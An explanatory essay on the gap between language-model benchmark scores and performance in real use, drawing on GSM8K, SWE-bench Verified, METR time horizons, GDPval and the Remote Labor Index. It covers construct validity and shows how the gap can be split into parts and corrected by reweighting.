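# Why language model benchmark scores differ from performance in use, and how to find out by how much

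## What a benchmark score reports and what its readers want to know

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that people use to compare AI models. For large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, the tasks range from school arithmetic to repairing real software. The score is usually the percentage of tasks on which the model's output passed, but most readers want to know how well the model will do on their own work.

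If a model scores 60% on a set of software bugs, will it fix 60% of the bugs in your company's code? METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, opened a study with nearly the same question, and the software's maintainers then reviewed AI-written patches. At your company, the rate could be higher or lower than 60%. Your bugs are different, and your colleagues may describe them more vaguely than the test does, run the model inside another program, or reject a fix that passes every test because it makes the code harder to maintain. But they may also give the model only the easy bugs, or send a bad fix back with a comment and get a good one.

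### The terms

A *capability* is something a system can do across a range of situations, such as fixing software bugs. Nobody can test the whole range, so whoever builds a benchmark chooses specific tasks, a test set-up and a scoring rule to stand for it. These choices are the *operationalisation* of the capability. Two teams can operationalise the same capability differently and get different scores for the same model without either having made a mistake.

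The *scoring rule* is the procedure that turns a model's output into a mark. The marker can be a program that compares the answer with a key, another language model that follows a marking guide, or a person.

The *set-up* is everything around the model while it runs: the prompt, the tools, the memory, the number of attempts, the computing budget and the surrounding software, which engineers call the harness or scaffold. The set-up is easy to overlook because headlines attach scores to models. The main SWE-bench leaderboard, which ranks systems that repair software, lists simple loops around a single model alongside systems that make several attempts and review them, so its scores reflect both the model and the set-up. *Elicitation* is the effort that testers spend on prompts, tools and budget to get a model's best performance. Government evaluators warn in the International Network for Advanced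 AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) that too little elicitation produces a score below what the model can do. They add that elicitation can also overfit, so they want testers to tune prompts on one set of questions and report results on another.

*Deployment* means putting the model to work in a product or an office. *Performance in use* is how well the deployed system does the tasks its users bring to it, by the standard that matters to them. That standard differs from one user to the next. A hobbyist may want code that runs, while a bank may want code that its auditors can follow. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a draft from the American standards institute, accordingly builds the assessment around an organisation's own objectives.

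That leaves the *gap*, the benchmark score minus performance in use:

gap = S − U

where S is the score and U is performance in use, on a common scale. If the model with the 60% score produces acceptable fixes for 45% of your bugs, the gap is 15 percentage points. If it manages 70%, the gap is −10. The common scale takes some care, since a share of passed tests and a count of hours saved do not subtract.

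### From phenomenon to claim: the example of GSM8K

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 language model benchmarks, treats a benchmark as a chain. It starts with a phenomenon, the abstract thing somebody wants to measure (psychologists call it a *construct*). A task stands in for the phenomenon, a scoring rule turns the answers into a score, and the score supports a claim about the phenomenon. The paper's example is GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems introduced in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI, 2021). The phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer word problems, the scoring rule is an exact match with the right answer, and the claim is that a model can or cannot reason.

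GSM8K represents multi-step mathematical reasoning with about 8,500 problems written by people, of which Cobbe and colleagues kept 1,000 for the test. Each problem takes two to eight steps of elementary arithmetic, and a bright middle school pupil should be able to solve them all. In one, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies and shares them equally among 16 people, so each gets 96 / 16 = 6. Geometric proofs and engineers' load estimates also take multi-step mathematical reasoning, but GSM8K contains neither. This omission isn't a fault, because Cobbe and colleagues deliberately kept the concepts simple and wanted problems that were hard for the models of 2021 but not hopeless.

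The model writes out a solution, but only the final answer is scored, so a solution that reaches the right answer by flawed reasoning still passes. Cobbe and colleagues noted that this happens with some solutions when they used the same test of correctness to label training examples. A correct answer can also be marked wrong because the answer key is wrong, as in one of the sample problems they print. Tina buys three 12-packs of soda for a party of six; three people drink 3 cans each, two drink 4 each and one drinks 5. They drink 22 cans in total, which leaves 14, but the printed solution adds a stray 3 to the cans drunk and arrives at 11. A model that answers 14 would be marked wrong by exact match against that key. Cobbe and colleagues put the share of problems with errors that break them at under 2%, so such errors hardly change a total score, though they matter when comparing two models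 that are both close to 100%.

A score also depends on how the test is set up. Language models in 2021 often made arithmetic mistakes, so Cobbe and colleagues gave theirs a calculator, which took over whenever the model wrote a calculation in a special notation. Bean and colleagues would prefer the benchmark itself to handle the arithmetic, so that scores do not vary with the tester's set-up. The number of attempts also affects the score. On GSM8K, Cobbe and colleagues reported both the share of problems that a model solved with one guess and the share that it solved at least once in 100 guesses. The first is closer to homework, where a pupil gets one guess.

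Most of the trouble lies in the last step, from score to claim, because the same score can be used to support claims of very different strength. If a model scores 90%, the weakest claim is that it gave the expected final answer to about 900 of these 1,000 problems in this set-up. The claim that it would do about as well on new problems of the same sort assumes that the test problems were not in its training data. The claim that it can reason mathematically also assumes that the right answers came from reasoning and that school word problems are a fair sample of mathematics. The claim that it can reason in general is stronger still. Cobbe and colleagues themselves attribute the difficulty of the problems to a mixture of reading the question properly and thinking through the steps, so a wrong answer may come from a failure at either. Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K a generally valid measure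 of performance on grade school mathematics, but they doubt interpretations that extend from "math problems" to "logical reasoning".

A firm that reads "90% on mathematical reasoning" and buys the model to check expense reports has gone a step beyond even the largest of these claims, since nobody has tested the model on expense reports. *Construct validity* is the degree to which a score supports claims about the construct. Here the score could have high construct validity for school problems and almost none for expense reports.

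### SWE-bench Verified and the time horizon

Two other measurements come up often in work on the gap because both are designed to resemble real jobs more closely than school problems do.

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real bug reports and feature requests, called issues, from 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *SWE-bench*, built the original set of 2,294 issues from past repairs that the projects had accepted. The model gets the text of the issue and the code as it stood before the repair, and writes a change to the code, called a patch. The patch passes if it applies cleanly and all the associated tests succeed, including at least one that failed before the original repair. The model cannot see the tests. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how professional software developers made the smaller set by screening out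 issues with vague descriptions or unfair tests. They missed some, and Epoch AI, a research institute that runs the benchmark itself, now labels it "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

The *time horizon* expresses a score in human working time. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, defined the 50% time horizon as the time that humans typically take over tasks which a model completes half the time. To find it, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the organisation pays skilled professionals to do most of the tasks against the clock, runs the model on the same tasks, and fits a curve to the model's chance of success:

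p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a skilled human needs, b is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the horizon, the value of t at which the chance of success is one half. The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR (2026) enlarged the collection from 170 to 228. A two-hour horizon describes how difficult the tasks are, not how long the model works alone. On the tasks it completes, the model is usually several times faster than a person.

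### Who relies on scores

NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* counts procurement specialists and business decision-makers among the users of evaluation reports. Buyers like these make one of two inferences. The ambitious one is about level: the model scores 60%, so it will handle about 60% of our cases. This needs a gap near zero. More often the buyer only wants to choose between two products and reasons that the one with the higher score will serve better. That inference can survive a large gap, provided that the gap is similar for both, as a little algebra shows:

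U(A) − U(B) = [S(A) − S(B)] − [gap(A) − gap(B)]

If product A scores 70% on a benchmark and product B scores 65%, and both do 30 points worse in use, A is still the better choice. But if A does 30 points worse and B only 20, A ends at 40% and B at 45%, so B is better. Even a buyer who doesn't need to know exactly how well each product performs therefore needs to know whether the gap between benchmark score and performance in use differs between products.

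AI developers use benchmark scores to decide which changes improved a model and to judge risk. In 2024, OpenAI was using SWE-bench as one of several tests of whether a model could act autonomously enough to count as a "Medium" risk under its safety framework. When judging risk, developers often infer from a low score that a model does not yet have a capability. A buyer loses money when a score is too high, but a company checking for dangerous abilities has more to fear from a score that is too low. Weak elicitation, which fails to draw out everything a model can do, is therefore a serious defect in a test used for this purpose.

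Regulators need to know whether a result holds outside the laboratory at all. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science calls this property external validity, and notes that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires evaluations to demonstrate it. While a hospital can try a model on its own records, a regulator has to draw conclusions about a great many deployments, most of which it will never see.

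Forecasters use a series of benchmark scores to estimate when models will reach a given capability. They usually plot the time horizons of successive models, fit a straight line to the logarithms and extend it. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of software, does this for horizons of a working day (8 hours), week (40), month (167) and year (2,000), and presents the resulting dates as an extrapolation rather than a forecast that products will be replaced. Kwa and colleagues projected that AI systems would be able to automate many month-long software tasks within five years if their results generalise to real-world software tasks. Whether that condition holds depends on the gap between benchmark scores and performance in use, and the condition is easily lost when somebody copies the chart.

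Even if benchmark scores matched performance in use, time horizons would be easy to misread. METR's tasks are self-contained, so METR compares a two-hour task to what a new hire or a freelancer could finish in two hours. An engineer who has known the code for years may need much less time. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) refits the curve with fewer assumptions and concludes that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI systems than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A 50% horizon also doesn't mean that every shorter task can be handed over to the AI. METR (2026) points out in a note on the measure's limits that some work is only worth automating at a success rate of 98% or more.

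### Why the gap can have either sign

People who talk about "the gap" usually mean that models perform worse in use than on benchmarks, and there are good reasons to expect this. Test tasks tend to have clear instructions and a definite end, because otherwise a program could not mark them. Developers also train models extensively on tasks that a program can mark, so, as METR observes, it is hard to write a test of this kind that does not overestimate real-world performance at least somewhat.

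But some features of benchmarks tend to make scores lower than performance in use. METR, like most makers of benchmarks, mainly writes tasks that current models cannot do but might manage in a year or two, whereas a company's backlog may be mostly routine jobs. A model in a test often gets one attempt and no feedback, while a user can say what is wrong and ask again.

Marking can also be too strict. OpenAI describes an issue from the original SWE-bench in which a user complains that a function ignores its "copy" setting. Making the setting work is an obvious fix and would give the user what the report asked for, but it would score zero. The hidden test instead requires the program to warn that the setting is being phased out, in the exact words that the project's programmers agreed on in a discussion the model never sees.

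## Why a score measures one version of a capability

A score records what a model did with particular software bugs, but "this model can fix software bugs" is a claim about bugs that nobody has given it yet. People commonly infer the claim from the score, and this is often harmless, but whether the inference is justified depends on what "can" means.

### What "can" means

A colleague who speaks Portuguese still has that ability while she is asleep, even though she would fail an oral exam at that moment. Philosophers have long handled such cases with a conditional: she can speak Portuguese because she would succeed if she tried in suitable conditions.

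Roughly, a language model has a capability if there are some conditions in which it reliably succeeds at a range of suitable tasks whenever it "tries". It counts as trying to do a task when doing that task is the best explanation of its output, which doesn't require the model to want anything. You can check whether a model is trying by changing the input. Say a firm asks a model whether a $310 hotel bill breaks a $250 limit, and the model answers yes. If it is comparing the two amounts, its answer should change to no when the bill drops to $210 and stay the same when somebody rewords the question. If it still answers yes at $210, it may be flagging every hotel bill, in which case its original answer was correct only by coincidence.

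On this view, right answers are not evidence of a capability if they come from luck or a memorised answer key. Wrong answers don't prove that the model lacks the capability, because poor test conditions, such as a clumsy prompt, may have kept the model from using it. Similarly, your colleague can't speak Portuguese while asleep but still knows the language.

A language model may succeed at a task in some set-ups and fail in others. Every benchmark fixes the set-up, so a low score shows that the model fails in that one. Saying that the model can't do the task is a claim about every set-up anyone might devise. People who test for dangerous abilities need to make that larger claim, which is why they worry so much about elicitation. A buyer needs to know whether the model succeeds in the conditions of their own office, and success in other conditions is of little use to them.

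Performance in use also depends on how often the model attempts the task it was given. Suppose a firm gives a model 100 expense reports to check. The model checks 80 of them and gets 76 right, but it misreads the request for the other 20 and writes summaries instead. Its 95% success rate on the reports it tried to check supports the claim that it can check expense reports, but the firm got only 76 usable checks from 100 reports.

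"The model" can mean the trained network alone, with everything else, including the hidden instructions and content filters, treated as conditions. This definition suits researchers, who vary those conditions between experiments. Customers who buy a finished product can't vary most of them, so they would do better to treat the whole product as what has or lacks the capability.

The test for trying relies on changes that should make no difference to the answer, and these are hard to find in translation, where almost any change to a sentence changes the right answer. A generous tester could also excuse any failure by saying the model wasn't trying. If the model tries on only a few tasks, its successes on them are weak evidence.

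### Three accounts of construct validity

All of this assumes that the test contains the right kind of task. That is easy to check if the capability is comparing two sums of money, but much harder if it is reasoning. Psychologists faced this problem first, because they can't measure intelligence or anxiety directly. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, groups their answers into three accounts and argues about which one suits language models.

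Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl introduced construct validity in 1955. They held that a construct gets its meaning from its place in a *nomological network*, a web of expected relations between the construct, other constructs and things people can observe. To validate a test, you check whether its scores relate to other scores as the network predicts.

Freiesleben works through the example of reasoning. He takes his network from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a widely used map of human mental abilities with narrow tasks at the bottom, broad capabilities such as reasoning in the middle, and a general factor at the top. The researcher first builds a benchmark for each narrow task, such as continuing a number sequence or judging a syllogism. Each benchmark should contain representative items (*content validity*) and agree with independently built benchmarks of the same task (*concurrent validity*).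 The reasoning score is then a weighted average:

R = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

Here s₁ to sₙ are the scores on the narrow tasks, and the weights w₁ to wₙ, which add up to one, reflect how much each task contributes to reasoning. The last step is to compare R with other scores across many models. R should rise with scores for working memory, which the theory links to reasoning (*convergent validity*), and be unrelated to scores for emotional intelligence, which the theory treats as separate (*discriminant validity*). *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) applies the same two checks to mathematics: scores on MATH, FrontierMath and other mathematics benchmarks should rise and fall together, and this pattern should be to some degree specific to mathematics. Factor analysis, a statistical method covered in a later section, is one way to look for this pattern.

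The network account specifies what "reasoning" is supposed to mean, which a single benchmark with "reasoning" in its title does not. Its weakness is that results contradicting the theory are ambiguous. If models score high on reasoning and low on working memory, the benchmarks may be poor, the theory may not fit language models, or both may be true, and the correlations don't show which.

Samuel Messick, in 1989, and later Michael Kane argued that validity belongs to an interpretation or use of a score, not to the score itself. An interpretation or use is more or less justified, depending on the assumptions that connect it to the score. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) turns this into a procedure for machine learning. You state the conclusion you want, list the conditions that would make it follow from the score, gather evidence for and against each condition,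 and limit the conclusion to what the evidence supports. Kane compares the steps in such an argument to the spans of a bridge, because the failure of one can be enough to make the whole argument fail.

The table applies their scheme to the firm from the previous section that sees "90% on mathematical reasoning" and considers buying the model to check expense reports.

| Step | Conclusion | What has to hold |
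|---|---|---|
| Generalisation | The model would get about 90% on new problems from the same source | The test problems are independent of the model, come from a random sample and are numerous enough |
| Extrapolation | It would do about as well on other mathematics benchmarks | Results hold up on related problems and under other scoring rules |
| Conceptualisation | It is that good at mathematical reasoning | The problems capture what matters about mathematical reasoning, cover its main kinds, and earn marks that reflect success |
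| Decision | The firm should use it for expense reports | The decision rule reflects what the firm gains and loses, is fair to different groups and has no harmful wider effects |

Statistics can measure most of the uncertainty in generalisation. With 1,000 randomly chosen problems and a score of 90%, the margin of error is about two percentage points either way. No formula gives the margin of error for the other steps, where a firm could easily be wrong by 20 points.

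When researchers used the original method to collect new images for ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark, models did about 11% to 14% worse on them than on the old ones, but their ranking stayed the same. Freiesleben and Zezulka therefore recommend drawing a narrower conclusion from ImageNet. They accept the rankings as evidence of progress but advise against reading the scores as error rates for image classification in general.

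The weakness of the argument account is its breadth. If validity covers every use of a score, including the ethical consequences, it is hard to say where anyone establishes it. Freiesleben also complains that the account contains a lot about what to do with a measurement of reasoning but little about what reasoning is.

Under Denny Borsboom's 2004 causal account, a test is valid if the construct it measures exists and differences in the construct cause differences in the scores. A thermometer is valid because temperature exists and moves the mercury. The account is hard to apply to language models because nobody has found reasoning inside one. Researchers have traced the mechanisms behind narrow behaviours, such as addition, but Freiesleben doubts that this shows much about something as broad as reasoning. If researchers did trace reasoning to a mechanism, the causal account, unlike the other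 accounts, would offer a way to tell a model that reasons from one that merely produces the same answers.

Freiesleben concludes that the network account is the best available, because it doesn't require anyone to believe that reasoning exists as a thing inside the model, and it gives the word more meaning than the argument account does. Borsboom objected that few terms in psychology, if any, can be defined by their relations to other terms. Freiesleben answers that psychologists have had to work with sparse networks because it is hard to test the same people on dozens of constructs, whereas a language model can be given any number of tests. Borsboom also objected that correlations are never enough. Freiesleben replies that a causal structure, if there is one, should produce such correlations, so checking for them is at least a necessary test.

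In their joint paper, Freiesleben and Zezulka give the best reply to this case. They point out that people who use language models usually care about particular tasks, and that nobody knows how closely the models' "cognition" resembles ours. A network borrowed from human psychology may therefore sort the scores into categories that fit people but not models. Freiesleben defends the network on the grounds that readers will understand "reasoning" as they would for a person, so the technical meaning should match. This is a good argument about how to label benchmarks, but it gives much less reason to think that a score that fits the network will predict how the expense reports turn out.

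The accounts overlap in practice. Kane accepted that claims about abstract constructs usually need a network to support them. Freiesleben says that anyone who uses a reasoning score to pick a model for filling in tax forms must check that the score correlates with skill at tax forms (*criterion validity*). The argument account is the more useful place to start for a buyer who wants to know the size of the gap, because its first step is to establish what the score is for.

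### Leaving parts out and letting other skills in

A test can leave out part of the capability it is meant to measure, which psychologists call *construct underrepresentation*. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, an American mathematics exam that students take without a calculator, so its questions use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A high score on a benchmark that reuses these questions doesn't show how well a model handles large, awkward numbers, which are harder for language models.

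The opposite fault is to measure skills that aren't part of the construct (*construct irrelevance*, or overrepresentation in Freiesleben's terms). A benchmark of medical knowledge might require every answer in JSON, a strict format for exchanging data between programs. A model that names the right drug but misplaces a bracket then loses the mark. Bean and colleagues found that 21.1% of the benchmarks they reviewed required structured formats like this. Irrelevant skills can also raise a score, as when a model has memorized the answer to a question from its training data.

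Whether a skill is irrelevant depends on what you want the score for. A misplaced bracket doesn't matter to a doctor who reads the answers on a screen, so the score understates how useful the model would be to her. But if the hospital's software has to read the same answers, the misplaced bracket is a failure and should lower the score.

### What 445 benchmarks do about it

Bean and colleagues studied how often benchmark builders deal with these problems. They began with 46,114 papers from six leading machine learning and language processing conferences, covering 2018 to 2024 for half of the conferences and 2020 to 2024 for the rest. A keyword search narrowed these to 2,189. GPT-4o mini, a small language model, then removed papers that were clearly off the subject, leaving 522. Finally, 29 experts read those and kept 445.

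One expert coded each paper with a fixed list of questions about the phenomenon, the task, the scoring and the claims. To see how far the answers depended on the reader, the team had 46 papers reviewed twice. Average agreement came to 0.524 on the Brennan–Prediger kappa, which corrects for chance:

κ = (p − 1/q) / (1 − 1/q)

where p is the share of cases on which two readers agree and q is the number of possible answers. Zero means no better than guessing and one means perfect agreement. On a yes-or-no question, 0.524 would mean that the readers agreed about 76% of the time. That is moderate. The broad pattern in the review is believable, but it would be unwise to make much of a difference of a few points between two of its figures.

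Most of the papers (78.2%) define what their benchmark is meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions (47.8%) are of contested concepts such as harmlessness. Only about two in five of all the benchmarks therefore have a widely agreed definition. Fewer than 10% use complete real-world tasks, and 28.5% rely entirely on invented ones, such as asking a model what the characters in a made-up conversation believe. Many also use convenience sampling, which means taking whatever data is easily available. 12.3% of the benchmarks rely on it entirely, and another 27.0% use it in part.

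Only 16.0% of the papers used statistical tests or uncertainty estimates to compare results, so readers of most of the papers have no formal way to tell a real difference between models from noise. Slightly more than half (53.4%) offered evidence that the benchmark measures what it claims to. About a third (32.4%) compared the benchmark with a human baseline, and 31.2% compared it with a more realistic setting.

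A benchmark may be good even if its authors never discuss validity. The review describes what builders did and reported, and it doesn't estimate how much any score differs from performance in use. It also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review, including some of the most quoted.

The recommendations take the form of a checklist with eight headings. In brief:

1. Define the phenomenon, say what the definition excludes, and measure its components separately.
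2. Measure nothing else. Test side demands such as output format on their own, and check any software that extracts the answers.
3. Choose tasks that represent the whole range, and include variations that are known to trip models, such as rewordings.
4. When reusing old data, report its weaknesses and compare results on the old and new versions.
5. Prepare for *contamination*, the leaking of test material into training data, by checking for it and keeping some tasks secret.
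6. Report the sample size and the uncertainty, and describe any human raters.
7. Study the errors to see whether they come from a lack of the target skill or from something else.
8. Argue for the benchmark's validity, including why its tasks and scoring rule suit the definition and how it relates to real applications.

Bean and colleagues want builders to use the list when designing a benchmark and then publish it with the benchmark, giving a reason for every item they skipped. That would help a buyer quickly see what a score leaves out. Still, a builder could satisfy every item without watching anyone use a model for real work, because the last heading requires an argument about real applications, not a measurement of them.

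### Two versions of "can do paid professional work"

GDPval, from OpenAI, and the Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, both use human graders to test whether AI can do work that people get paid for. Their results are so far apart that someone who had seen only one would badly misjudge the other.

Greg Burnham, who leads the benchmarking team at Epoch AI, describes the tasks in GDPval as very self-contained. They come from a wide range of digital work. The model receives an assignment and the documents it needs, can search the web, and returns what is basically a document, often just a text file.

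In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) used entire freelance jobs as test tasks. They bought samples of past work from freelancers on Upwork, an online marketplace, and added a few dozen projects from elsewhere. The 240 projects in the final set include game development, architecture, product design and data analysis. Each comes with the brief, the input files and a human professional's finished work. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200, though a few took more than 100 hours or cost more than $10,000.

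An AI agent, a model that uses software tools to complete a job, gets the brief and the files and produces its own version. Graders compare this with the professional's version and judge whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. To pass, it must satisfy the brief at least as well as the professional's version. The researchers used an overall judgement because they had tried detailed marking guides and found that a design could meet every listed point and still fall short of professional standards.

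When the Remote Labor Index came out in October 2025, the best agent passed 2.5% of the projects, or about six, but Mazeika and colleagues describe models as near human parity on GDPval. In a later podcast, Burnham says that GDPval is close to saturated, meaning that models have little room left to improve on it, and that the Remote Labor Index is "definitely not". The 2.5% is now a year old and shouldn't be taken as a measure of current models, but the gap between the two results at the time is still relevant here.

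Mazeika and colleagues report that the graders agreed with one another more than 94% of the time. This is weak evidence that the grades are reliable, because nearly all the projects failed, and two graders who each passed 2.5% of them at random would agree on pass or fail about 95% of the time. The severity of the failures is a better reason to believe the result. Burnham mentions a test case in which an agent had to draw the Superman logo and submitted an unrecognisable blob, which is easy to reject. He expects grading to get harder as the work improves.

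In these two tests, whether AI could do paid professional work depended on what counted as the work. It nearly could in GDPval, where the work is a well-defined document, but almost never could in the index by Mazeika and colleagues, where the work is a whole project that may end in an animation or a building design. Mazeika and colleagues similarly read GDPval as evidence that AI can help with many kinds of professional work, and their index as a test of whether it can take over a project from start to finish.

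The Remote Labor Index is closer to a freelancer's working life, but it still measures only one version of the capability. It excludes work that requires dealing with other people, work whose results take time to appear (such as improving a website's search ranking), and work that graders couldn't easily inspect in a browser (such as back-end programming). The final set covers 23 of Upwork's 64 categories. A company that mainly needs back-end programmers would learn little from the 2.5% result, and one that mainly needs short written reports would learn more from GDPval.

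### How far to read a score

On Epoch AI's podcast, Burnham said that people get into trouble by reading too much into benchmark scores. For example, GPQA Diamond is a set of science questions often described as PhD-level. A model that does well on it will also do well on other self-contained, graduate-level science questions, provided that nobody trained it on the test, but the benchmark doesn't measure how much that helps a working scientist. Similarly, Burnham thinks a high score on GDPval means that you can hand over self-contained tasks, and that it would have been foolish to expect the automation of whole jobs. He uses an analogy from Florian Brand, who worked with Epoch on a report about such benchmarks. AI systems that fix bugs and add small features have changed how programmers spend their days without replacing the profession, and something similar could happen to other office workers.

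Adamczewski accepts the rule but doubts that it is easy to follow, because it's hard to say which tasks count as similar. He also thinks there is a more systematic problem, because he has repeatedly seen models do very well on benchmarks designed to capture something broad and then prove less useful in the real world than expected. If told in 2020 that AI would answer questions like those in GPQA, he would have predicted far larger effects on the economy than had appeared when models were getting about half of them right, though he puts part of this down to his own naivety. GDPval is another of his examples, since he recalls OpenAI presenting it as a leading indicator of automation and thinks it hasn't worked as one. He suspects that long, messy tasks may be inherently difficult to turn into benchmarks.

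Burnham replies that the effects have been large. Investors have put enormous sums into AI, and a growing number of consumers pay for it. He adds that coding agents have proved useful even on tasks that don't obviously resemble the benchmarks, though he suspects this is partly because companies train their models on many more kinds of tasks than outsiders see.

Adamczewski's evidence is too weak to support his conclusion. An economic forecast can fail for reasons unrelated to the benchmark, such as how quickly firms adopt new tools. To show that the scores themselves mislead, he would have to compare them with how well the models did the work people gave them. But his question about similarity is fair, and Burnham's rule is of limited use without an answer to it. "Self-contained" is a good start, because someone with a pile of expense reports can at least ask whether the pile contains everything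 the model needs or whether some of it is known only to a colleague in accounts.

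## Splitting the gap into parts

Even if a firm's expense reports look just like the ones in a benchmark, and each contains everything the model needs, the firm's success rate can differ from the benchmark score. The firm may run the model with different tools, reject answers that the benchmark would pass, or employ people who reply to the model when an answer looks wrong. The gap can therefore come from the set-up, the scoring or the people, as well as from the tasks.

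Both the score and performance in use are averages over tasks:

S = Σ p(x) · m(x; test set-up, test scoring rule, test users)

U = Σ q(x) · m(x; deployed set-up, users' standard, real users)

Here x is a task, p(x) and q(x) are its shares of the test and of real use, and m is the chance that the model's output passes. The "test users" are often nobody at all, just a script that sends the prompt and collects the answer. To get from S to U, you swap one element at a time and note what each swap does:

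U − S = (V₁ − S) + (V₂ − V₁) + (V₃ − V₂) + (U − V₃)

V₁ is the success rate on the real tasks with everything else as in the test. V₂ adds the deployed set-up, V₃ then adds the users' standard, and the last bracket adds the real users. The sum is the gap with its sign reversed, so a negative part makes the system do worse in use.

You could attribute the effect of a vague request to the task or to the person who wrote it. Here, the wording of the opening request counts as part of the task, and the people part covers what users do afterwards, such as answering a question, correcting a mistake or giving up. Using the same division throughout matters more than which division you choose, because switching between them could count the same effect twice.

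### An invented example

The numbers in this example are made up. A model that repairs software succeeds on 80% of clear requests and 40% of vague ones. Clear requests make up 90% of the test but only 30% of requests at the company using the model. The company's set-up lets the model search past repairs, which raises its success rate by 10 percentage points on both types. The company's engineers accept three quarters of the fixes that pass the test's scoring rule. They accept or reject each fix without sending any back for revision, so the people part is zero.

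| Swap | Success rate | Part |
|---|---|---|
| None (the benchmark) | 0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 40 = 76% | |
| Real tasks | 0.3 × 80 + 0.7 × 40 = 52% | −24 |
| Deployed set-up | 0.3 × 90 + 0.7 × 50 = 62% | +10 |
| Users' standard | ¾ × 62 = 46.5% | −15.5 |
| Real users | 46.5% | 0 |

The gap is 29.5 points. If the company looked only at that total, it would miss the fact that its set-up is helping.

We can also swap the scoring first, the tasks second and the set-up third. Accepting three quarters of the 76% leaves 57%, so the scoring part is −19 points. The real mix of tasks then lowers 57% to 39% (−18), and the better set-up raises 39% to 46.5% (+7.5). The total is still −29.5, but in this order the scoring appears to lower the result more than the tasks do.

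The order matters because the engineers reject a quarter of whatever passes. Their rejections remove 19 points (a quarter of 76) if they judge the fixes from the test, but 15.5 points (a quarter of 62) if they judge the fixes from the company's own requests and set-up. Similarly, the harder mix of tasks lowers the pass rate by 24 points but the acceptance rate by only 18.

Economists have the same problem when they ask how much of the difference between men's and women's wages comes from differences in experience and how much from different pay for the same experience. Biewen (2012), in *Additive Decompositions with Interaction Effects*, proves that the parts are the same whatever the order of the changes only if there are no interactions, meaning the effect of one change never depends on which others have already happened. In his extreme case, two people achieve something neither could have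 achieved alone, and it makes no sense to ask what percentage each contributed.

Biewen would report the effect of each change on its own and list the interactions separately. Compared with the test score, the company's tasks alone lower the result by 24 points, its set-up alone raises it by 10 and its engineers' standard alone lowers it by 19. These effects add up to −33 points, which is 3.5 too low. The interaction between tasks and scoring adds 6 points, because the engineers would have rejected some of the fixes lost to vague requests anyway. The interaction between set-up and scoring subtracts 2.5, because the engineers also reject a quarter of the extra fixes from the set-up.

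Another option is to average each part over all the orders, which game theorists call the Shapley value. This gives −21 for the tasks, +8.75 for the set-up and −17.25 for the scoring. *Why did the Model Fail?* (2022) likewise divides a model's change in performance so that the parts always add up to the total, even when one shift makes another worse. However, no actual change at the company would have exactly these average effects.

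To decide what to fix, the company should start from its present situation and calculate the effect of removing one difference. Training its staff to write requests as clear as the test's would raise the success rate from 46.5% to 64.5%, a gain of 18 points rather than the 24 in the table.

### When the mix changes and when the answers change

Machine learning researchers distinguish two kinds of distribution shift. In *covariate shift*, the mix of inputs changes while the right answer to each input stays the same. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) gives the example of hospitals that serve different populations but where the same symptoms indicate the same disease. The company's vague requests are a covariate shift, which shows up in the tasks part of the gap.

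In *concept shift*, the right answer to the same input changes. If an employee asks whether a $230 hotel room is within the limit, the right answer is yes at a company with a $250 limit and no at one with a $200 limit. This change appears in the scoring part of the gap, because the same output to the same request gets a different mark.

Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, work out how much of a drop in performance comes from each kind. One of their examples is a model that predicts from census data whether a person has a job. It is right 70% of the time in West Virginia, where its training data comes from, and 61% of the time in Maryland. There are three possible explanations:

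- Maryland has more of the people whom the model already found hard to predict in West Virginia. Giving those people more weight in the training data may help.
- People with the same characteristics are more or less likely to have a job in Maryland. The model then needs new data, or extra information that accounts for the difference.
- Maryland has kinds of people who hardly occur in West Virginia, and the model does badly on them. Somebody has to go and survey them.

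Cai and colleagues can compare the two states only on people who are reasonably common in both, because a group missing from West Virginia has no earlier relationship to compare with. They also warn that the line between the two explanations involving the mix of people is somewhat arbitrary.

Adding extra information works for language models too. If the prompt states the $200 limit, whether $230 is within it has the same answer everywhere, so the concept shift is removed. But the pass rate on a given request can also change because the company uses different tools or its users reply differently. Splitting the gap only into changed inputs and changed answers would count these effects as changed answers, so set-up and people need their own parts.

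### Reweighting a score

If only the mix of tasks has changed, you can correct the score without running the model again. You sort the test tasks into types, estimate each type's share of real use, and weight the results accordingly:

V₁ = Σ pₖ · wₖ · sₖ, with wₖ = qₖ / pₖ

Here pₖ and qₖ are the shares of type k in the test and in use, and sₖ is the success rate on that type. In the invented example, clear requests get a weight of 0.3/0.9 = 1/3 and vague ones get 0.7/0.1 = 7. The result is 0.9 × 1/3 × 80 + 0.1 × 7 × 40 = 52%, as in the table. When tasks fall into distinct types, as they do here, the p's cancel, leaving an average of the success rates weighted by the shares in use. The weights become useful when tasks don't fall into distinct types and you have to estimate how much more or less common each task is in use than in the test. Statisticians call this *importance weighting*, and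 the paper with the hospital example credits it to Shimodaira in 2000.

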